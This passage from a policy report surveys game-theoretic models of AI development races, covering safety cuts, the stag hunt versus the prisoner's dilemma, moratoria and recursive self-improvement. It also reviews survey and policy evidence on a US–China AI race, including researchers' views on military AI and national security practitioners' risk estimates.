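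Much of the disagreement about whether coordination is realistic concerns which of these games describes the real situation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an international race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour racing often assume, a race would also raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. States that put survival first should therefore, in their view, prefer to cooperate. The argument works only for governments that accept this view of the risks, because a government that considers the danger modest is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

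### How much safety a racing team gives up

Real developers can also cut safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, assumes that *n* teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and some maximum *μ* equally likely, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions matter.

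A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level and one of them cuts its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of causing a disaster, which arises only if the team wins, as it does with probability 1/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

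s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

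| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how far ahead or behind they are. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is 0.3 ahead and that enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping just below 0.2. The runner-up would still have almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could catch up only by taking no precautions at all. A close race is therefore very dangerous when the teams know it's close. A leader that doesn't know how near its rivals are has less reason to cut safety so far.

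Adding teams always increases the danger when teams know either no one's capability or everyone's. When each team knows only its own, adding teams reduces the danger if skill matters enough. At *μ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

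These figures aren't forecasts. Setting *μ* to 1 assumes that abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the entire gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, and nobody has measured whether this is close to true of frontier AI. The directions of the effects are more informative, and later work supports the one for the number of teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

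A developer has two motives to go too fast: the prize for being first and the fact that others bear most of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three laboratories to estimate how much each motive contributes. When the laboratories race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that is best for all three together, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of this gap in risk, though the contest's share is 65% when averaged over both orders of removing the two motives. Making each laboratory bear all of the harm it causes would close more than half of the gap even if the contest continued. The 18 months and the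 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these results show what would follow if that scenario were roughly right.

### What makes cooperation more likely

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing at OpenAI, discuss companies that would all like to be more careful than competition allows. They count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, so companies can cooperate and still compete on everything else.

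Their analysis uses a general version of the two games above. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates and its rival doesn't, *c* when it exploits a cooperative rival, and *d* when neither cooperates. If *p* is the chance that the rival cooperates, cooperating is rational when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each term corresponds to one of five factors that favour cooperation, which Askell and colleagues call high trust (a higher *p*), shared upside (a higher *a*), low exposure (a higher *b*), low advantage (a lower *c*) and shared downside (a lower *d*). In the stag hunt above, a developer had to be 67% sure that its rival would cooperate. The table shows how far this threshold falls if one payoff changes by a single point.

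| Factor | Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual slowing pays 5.75 instead of 4.75 | 46% |
| Low exposure | Slowing alone pays 1 instead of 0 | 40% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays 3 instead of 4 | 46% |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing pays 0.5 instead of 1.5 | 40% |

A policy that protects developers who slow down alone can thus help as much as one that punishes racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, no one-point change is enough, because racing alone scores 3.25 points more than mutual slowing. Until that advantage is gone, a developer does better by racing even if it fully trusts the other to slow down.

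Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A company that shows it is cooperating gives its rivals a reason to cooperate, which makes its own cooperation safer, while suspicion gives them a reason not to. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend joint research, more outside oversight, stronger incentives to meet safety standards, and correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals. They also cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Such a promise would reduce what a rival loses by being careful, but only if the rival believes it.

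They admit they are analysing the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable. In many industries, companies that arrive later do better because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. If that were true of AI, the pressure to race would be much weaker.

### When a state would choose a moratorium

In both worked games, a disaster leaves a developer no worse off than losing the race. Most people would consider extinction much worse than losing. If a disaster counts as −30 instead of 0, and the chances are the original 95%, 80% and 70%, the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival slows down, slowing gives 3.25 and racing gives 2. If the rival races, slowing gives −6 and racing gives −5.5. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, even though the developers think a disaster no more likely than before. If a disaster counts as worse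 than −35, slowing down is best whatever the rival does.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this reasoning to two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence or declare a moratorium. They argue that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, contrary to the common view. In their model, a state that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage and *W* = 1 means the winner takes everything. Both states suffer a loss of *C* in a catastrophe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

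Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), let *L* be the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let *σ* be the uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence is possible. With *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, a state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses when

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. It prefers to pause even if its rival races when

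C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

For two equally strong states, *L* is one half and the formulas give these ranges for *C*:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race | Either is stable, so trust decides | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

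In the first row, a state would join a moratorium it trusted if it considered a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but it would pause alone only if it considered a catastrophe about nine times as bad. A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty makes pausing easier to justify.

When one state is stronger, the leader may pause while the weaker state races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". With the settings in the first row and a capability lead of 0.2, the leader should pause whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The weaker state has less to lose by gambling, so it pauses only when *C* exceeds 3.6. Subversion occurs between these two values of *C*.

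These results rebut the claim that states can never have a selfish reason to stop. But a state that "pauses" in this model takes no risk and can still win, so pausing is more like very careful development than a moratorium, under which nobody wins. A true halt would also delay the benefits of superintelligence, which might make halting less attractive. The model also assumes that the two states choose only once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

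Roussel and colleagues believe governments are moving towards the conditions for a moratorium, and cite open letters, opinion polls, international summits and new safety institutes. These suggest growing concern, but none measures *C*, which represents how a government weighs catastrophe against victory. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban.

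In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more guarded conclusion. They assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. If both countries think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks of haste, they tend to accelerate. If they think the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

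### Whether to start recursive self-improvement

At an event held by the nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, people debated whether recursive self-improvement is a prisoner's dilemma. The following month, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) tested the idea in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* using a game with one variable, *r*. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each process started gives a benefit of 1 only to the party that started it, but causes an expected harm of *r* to both.

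Conitzer considers two extremes. The risks may add up, so that two self-improvement processes cause twice the expected harm of one. Or they may not add up at all, for example if self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and we just don't know which.

| Expected harm (*r*) | If the risks add up | If a second process adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain 0.5 each | Both start and gain 0.75 each |
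| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma: both start and lose 0.5 each | Both start and gain 0.25 each |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Stag hunt: neither starts, or both start and lose 0.5 each |

When the risks add up, a prisoner's dilemma occurs only if *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below that range, both parties benefit from going ahead, and above it, a party that goes ahead harms itself more than it gains. When a second process adds no risk, a prisoner's dilemma never occurs, and any *r* above 1 gives a stag hunt.

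The truth is probably somewhere in between, as Conitzer says. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first, the same reasoning gives a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1 and a stag hunt when it is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, no one has a reason to start. People who think self-improvement is very dangerous should be wary of calling it a prisoner's dilemma, because on their own estimates, refusing to start may be in each party's interest, at least as long as the other refuses too.

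Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbours sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but a single candle would burn the whole house down if it is as flammable as they fear. Someone living there alone would never light one. But if the neighbour is already lighting candles, abstaining won't save the house, so one might as well enjoy them too. This resembles the argument that a company should go ahead because somebody else will anyway. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in this position, since doing nothing seems the natural default. The best explanation Conitzer can think of is habit. Companies have always built the next model, so everyone expects them to continue even though the next step is much more dangerous than earlier ones.

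The game assumes a clear decision to start, but companies are automating their research gradually. Conitzer suggests that people could create such a decision by defining a red line. A more basic problem is that *r* has no agreed value, and Conitzer doubts that anyone yet understands the risks well enough to estimate it.

### How real developers differ from the players in these games

Most of these models treat frontier companies as two identical players making a single choice. In practice, several companies and governments compete, some are ahead, and all of them revise their decisions every few months. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends a symmetric two-player race as a fair picture of the United States and China, but concedes that companies and smaller states may be players too. Accounting for these complications doesn't always improve the outlook.

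#### Repeated play

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they play it repeatedly, because one that races today can expect its rival to race tomorrow. Suppose A and B play the first game repeatedly, and each slows down until the other races, then races forever. Compared with mutual slowing, a developer that races first gains 3.25 in that round and loses 1.25 in every later one. Mutual slowing can then last if the chance of another round is always at least 72%. If a disaster also ends the game, racing puts future rounds at risk, and a chance of about 59% is enough.

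Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three-way pattern as in the simpler games when firms can adjust their speed continuously. In their model, two profit-seeking firms advance their technology while safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety. At low risk, the firms can't sustain pacing. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable. At high risk, pacing is stable but unconditional racing isn't. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing.

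In the intermediate case, a small difference in payoff may decide whether a firm races. In one example, a firm slightly in the lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival would then keep pace with it. If the rival would race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, or 1.5% more, so the leader races.

Repeated play encourages cooperation only if developers expect later rounds and care about them. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear retaliation, so cooperation could become harder as the danger increases.

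#### Uncertainty about who leads

Companies keep their strongest models private for some time, so rivals often don't know who is ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this ignorance helps because a leader who can't see a close rival has less reason to cut safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it does harm because a firm that has promised to slow down can speed up and build a lasting lead before anyone notices. The longer the firm can hide its progress, the more tempting breaking the promise becomes.

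The results differ because competitors can use information differently in the two models. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* set their safety level once, so they can use what they know about rivals only to decide how much safety to cut. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to detect cheating and respond. Transparency is therefore more valuable when there is already some agreement to enforce. Publishing capabilities without an agreement could make a close race worse.

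Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make firms less willing to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can stop for good, but each may suspect that its rival never will. With low trust, they always race until disaster. With more trust, they may both stop at once or race until disaster. If firms can quickly see whether a rival has stopped, each may prefer to wait for the other to go first, because it loses less by waiting. Somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop that would be possible with slower detection, although very fast detection makes it possible again.

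#### How people behave when they fall behind

The models assume that developers calculate their choices, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people played. Participants in 172 pairs repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which gave a larger immediate reward and moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

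Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but their rival's last move did. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the rival made an unsafe move. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, though the evidence was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results need to be confirmed in another experiment.

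A player's unsafe choices in the experiment endangered only that player, so it left out the main feature of catastrophic risk, which is that it endangers others too. Still, the experiment suggests that warnings about danger may have less effect than expected if developers mainly react to each other. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, raised a similar worry about governments, comparing the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warning that fear of falling behind could lead them to tolerate catastrophic risks.

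#### Reputation, customers and liability

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they don't usually abandon safety to do so. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. The same forces affect AI companies. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in shows that an accident can make a developer lose some of the time it gained by hurrying.

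But all three forces are weaker for frontier AI. Customers will pay more for a safer product only if they can recognise one, and even experts struggle to judge how a complex model will behave. Waiting to see which company has accidents doesn't help if the first serious accident is irreversible. Reputation may also matter less to a company that expects a lead so large that it will no longer need customers' goodwill.

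A more basic limit on liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion faces the same maximum penalty for a $1 trillion disaster as for one ten times worse, and after human extinction there would be no lawsuits at all. This matters because many victims of an AI disaster would be people who never bought the product, and a company has little reason to protect them unless the law makes it pay. Liability can still discourage smaller accidents that a company would survive, and it reduces catastrophic risk to the extent that precautions against those accidents also prevent catastrophes.

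## What researchers and policy experts say about a race between countries

Courts, regulators and customers can restrain a company that cuts back on safety, but they have much less power over a government that believes it is in an arms race. AI researchers have discussed arms races mostly in connection with weapons. US officials, company executives and scholars of international relations are more prominent than researchers in the debate over the wider race for advanced AI, and very little of the evidence comes from researchers in China.

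### What AI researchers think of military work

In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The signatories predicted that a global arms race would be almost inevitable if any major military power developed them. Such weapons need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap and to reach terrorists and dictators. They wanted a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control.

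Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how widely the field shared this opposition. In September and October 2019, they emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent was randomly assigned two of three kinds of military work and rated their support for other researchers in their country doing each, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

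| Type of military work | Average rating | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Most respondents therefore objected to particular uses of AI rather than to all work for the armed forces. In the survey, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and 9% opposed it. About 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the project in 2018.

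In the survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Fewer would probably follow through, since saying so in a survey carries no risk. But Project Maven shows that a company may back down even when only a small part of its staff objects.

Respondents also rated their trust in various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 it received from the American public. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively well among companies. Chinese companies scored lower than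 every American company on the list except Facebook.

Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. Reducing the risks of US–China competition came last, at about 1.8 out of 3, while most of the others scored around 2.5. The American public rated reducing these risks at 2.5. Zhang and colleagues warn that the question's wording may explain the researchers' low score, because a researcher could consider the risks real and still doubt that companies and governments can manage them.

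This evidence dates from 2019, when the strongest public language models could barely write a coherent page and few people expected AI to be central to relations between the great powers so soon. The dispute over weapons has continued. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous targeting and mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic's refusal concerned two of the uses that Zhang's respondents had been asked about, but it is not evidence of what a typical researcher now thinks.

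### The claim that the United States cannot stop because China will not

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of a pause on 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Axios quoted Bessent as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. President Donald Trump made a similar point that month, insisting that the United States would stay ahead and declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

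The idea of racing China to AGI predates the second Trump administration. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Biden's senior staff told reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from reaching AGI first, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites two company leaders, Altman and Amodei, as arguing that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

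U.S. officials disagree about what winning the race means. The Biden administration aimed to reach AGI first and restricted China's access to advanced chips for that purpose. Some of Trump's advisers have dismissed the idea that AGI is close. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. A slowdown at the frontier would matter much less in that contest, because a company can win foreign customers with the models it already has.

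Bessent's argument depends on the claims that China would keep developing AI if the United States paused, that China could then take the lead, and that the lead would be decisive.

The first claim is a reason to keep going only for a country that would pause if its rival did. So someone who refuses to pause because China won't is, taken literally, describing a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and in a stag hunt a joint pause is possible. Bessent may not have meant to concede this, although the *Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier in the year that he might lead official talks with China about AI.

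The second claim has good support. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. With a gap that small, the United States could lose its lead during even a fairly short pause if China continued at the same pace.

Whether a lead would be decisive is much less certain. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that a superintelligence could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, so that the rival's nuclear weapons no longer worked as a deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods. Other analysts expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare object to the word "race" because AI competition has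 no finish line and rivals quickly copy each other's advances.

That objection fits the history of AI so far, but recursive self-improvement could create something like a finish line if the first country to achieve it improved its systems faster than anyone could copy them. People who expect this have more reason to fear both coming second and the technology itself, because there would be less time to notice that a system was escaping human control.

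Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing: a rival may win, the competition may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI. Going faster can help only with the first. They think war could start from a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or because one country attacks before its rival's lead becomes permanent. They doubt either country would deliberately launch such an attack, partly because both have nuclear weapons and partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But this disbelief also makes governments less likely to guard against losing control of AI.

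### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They argue that the description can itself make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They accept that the description reflected some real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of skilled researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They recommend describing the work in other ways that would encourage cooperation.

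The stag hunt shows how words could have this effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a government needs to be 67% sure its rival will slow down before it slows down itself. It is 70% sure, but then the rival's officials declare that they will never pause, and it lowers its estimate to 60%. Racing is now its best choice, though neither the technology nor either side's preferences have changed. When it speeds up, the rival takes this as confirmation of its suspicions. In a prisoner's dilemma, the declaration would not change the government's best choice.

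Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that the story of a US–China race for decisive strategic advantage is largely untrue but could become self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage describing the existing race to AGI as mostly between companies based in the United States.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, including the writer of the Transformer article, have since traced who promotes the story. In 2017, Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more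 than 30 times in its recommendations for Trump's AI Action Plan, including when it argued for looser copyright rules and faster construction of data centres.

These examples are a good reason to check what companies say about China, but they don't show that the companies are wrong. People can profit from a true warning, and the article acknowledges that some who give this one are sincere. A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution treats the contest as real and describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and the other between the two superpowers.

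There is little direct evidence that talk of a race changes behaviour. The best example in the Transformer article is from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The US government had just published the AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. The remark fits the theory, but one person's comment, relayed by an American researcher who was there, can't establish that Chinese policy changed.

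Countries have raced against opponents who weren't racing. The United States built the atomic bomb partly for fear of a German one, although Germany had given up on a full-scale programme in 1942. In the late 1950s, Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles when it had built very few. But governments have also wrongly believed that a rival wasn't racing. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme to make them. These precedents can't replace evidence about China.

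### What Chinese officials and companies are trying to do

China's published plans mostly treat AI as a way to strengthen the economy. The government announced in 2017 that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Its main current strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI but says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

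The Chinese government's actions seem to match its publications. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which Transformer describes as necessary for a serious state-led attempt to build AGI by scaling up models. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their US rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its public share offering, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, sees Chinese developers racing to make AI more efficient, more widely used and better integrated with machines. He attributes this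 to both government policy and constraints on the industry.

This is fairly strong evidence that the Chinese government is not in an all-out race to superintelligence, but weaker evidence about what China would do if the United States paused.

The US government is not building AGI itself either. Private companies are running the American race, so they should be compared with Chinese companies, some of which have the same goal. Chinese companies spend less partly because the US limits the chips they can buy, and those that train smaller models for lack of chips might behave quite differently if they could get more. A country can also overtake a rival that has stopped just by continuing to improve its products, even if it never set out to win. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, although one large enough to compete at the frontier would need so many chips and so much electricity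 that it would be hard to hide completely.

China would therefore probably continue to develop AI during a unilateral American pause, as Bessent expects, but it might still agree to a joint one. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals would give up much less by slowing work on superintelligence than one that saw superintelligence as the key to world power. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks talk of a race makes this kind of engagement harder.

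### Evidence from researchers in China

English-language sources provide mostly indirect evidence of Chinese AI researchers' views. So few of Zhang's respondents worked in China that her team left them out of its results on trust in the armed forces. The team did report answers by where respondents took their first degree. Those who studied in China rated the risks of US–China competition at 2.26 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for those who studied in the United States and 1.59 for those who studied in Europe. The difference between the China-educated and US-educated groups could be due to chance. Researchers educated in China also trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those educated in the United States did. But many of the China-educated researchers had presumably emigrated, so their answers may not match those of colleagues who stayed.

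The larger surveys provide little evidence of Chinese researchers' views on pace. UCL's headline figures on pace combine its Chinese respondents with everyone else. AI Impacts found that researchers educated in Asia see more risk, but that finding covers a whole continent and does not concern pace.

The 2025 interviews add only second-hand reports. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, did not believe in an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

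Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If many of their colleagues agree, fewer researchers in China than in California will expect superintelligence soon, and Chinese researchers may find American fears of losing a race to it strange.

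Researchers can doubt a particular route to AGI and still be concerned about AGI itself. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, Hinton and Bengio, issued a joint statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, more than two years before staff at American companies asked for tools to pace automated AI research. Zhang Peng of Zhipu (now called Z.ai) later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. In 2026, two Chinese scientists appeared with US Senator Bernie Sanders at a Capitol Hill panel where Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation.

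These statements show that some leading researchers in China share the concerns of their Western colleagues and will say so in public. It isn't known how many others agree, because the organisers of joint meetings invite people who are open to cooperation, and nobody in China can safely campaign against government policy. The absence of protest letters from staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba therefore doesn't show that they are content with the pace. Calling for international rules carries little risk in China because the government supports such rules too, so such a call may express private conviction, official policy or both. An anonymous survey in Chinese that used AI Impacts' question about pace would be more informative than all of this evidence.

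### What national security practitioners think

Two surveys from 2026 cover people who advise or work for governments, most of whom are not AI researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, conducted the first with support from the Future of Life Institute. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 national security practitioners through professional contacts and received 111 responses (32%). All respondents were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for the US government.

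More than half (54%) thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% thought AI would lower it. In the part of the survey about nuclear weapons, which 42 people chose to answer, 72% were at least moderately concerned about an arms race to put AI into the systems that control those weapons.

Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also stated how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. In the most widely quoted result, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. In the report's foreword, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, say that "a majority of respondents" consider the risk to be at or above their limit.

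Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. About 25 of them (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine (16%) put it in the same range, and 22 (39%) put it lower. The first two groups make up the 61%, and their 34 members are 31% of the whole sample. Because the answers were ranges, the nine could have been slightly above or below their own limit. Many of the remaining respondents said they were too uncertain to name a limit, and nobody knows whether they would have put the risk above or below it.

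Even a solid majority would not have shown that practitioners want the United States to slow down, because they were estimating the risk from AI in general, including Chinese AI and AI used by terrorists. Someone who thinks the total risk is too high, but that most of it comes from adversaries, could reasonably want the United States to go faster. Adversaries' misuse of AI was the most common concern, and 72% placed it among their top three threats.

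When asked about speed and safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. In a sample of this size, the difference between the safety and speed groups is about three people. This was the survey's closest question to AI Impacts' question about pace, and the answers were similarly evenly split.

Sixty-one per cent of the practitioners wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. But they rated international coordination as the least effective of the available ways to reduce catastrophic risk, well behind testing and technical safeguards. Their views on weapons were similar to those of the researchers in 2019. Among the practitioners, 56% supported a ban on autonomous weapons that can kill without human authorisation, and 96% wanted only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

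The sample probably includes too many people with a strong interest in AI risk, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the answers don't reflect it.

### What foreign policy experts expect

In the other survey, 350 foreign policy experts gave the Council on Foreign Relations their forecasts for 2035, rather than their preferences. Brandt and Segal summarise the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that national regulators and courts would keep up with the technology. The experts considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement, though Brandt and Segal call the prospect dim. More than 70% named a serious accident as the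 most likely trigger for change.

People who expect fragmented governance may want a slowdown, oppose one or have no view. Their expectations can still affect policy, because an official who is sure there will be no agreement has little reason to work for one and more reason to prepare for a race.

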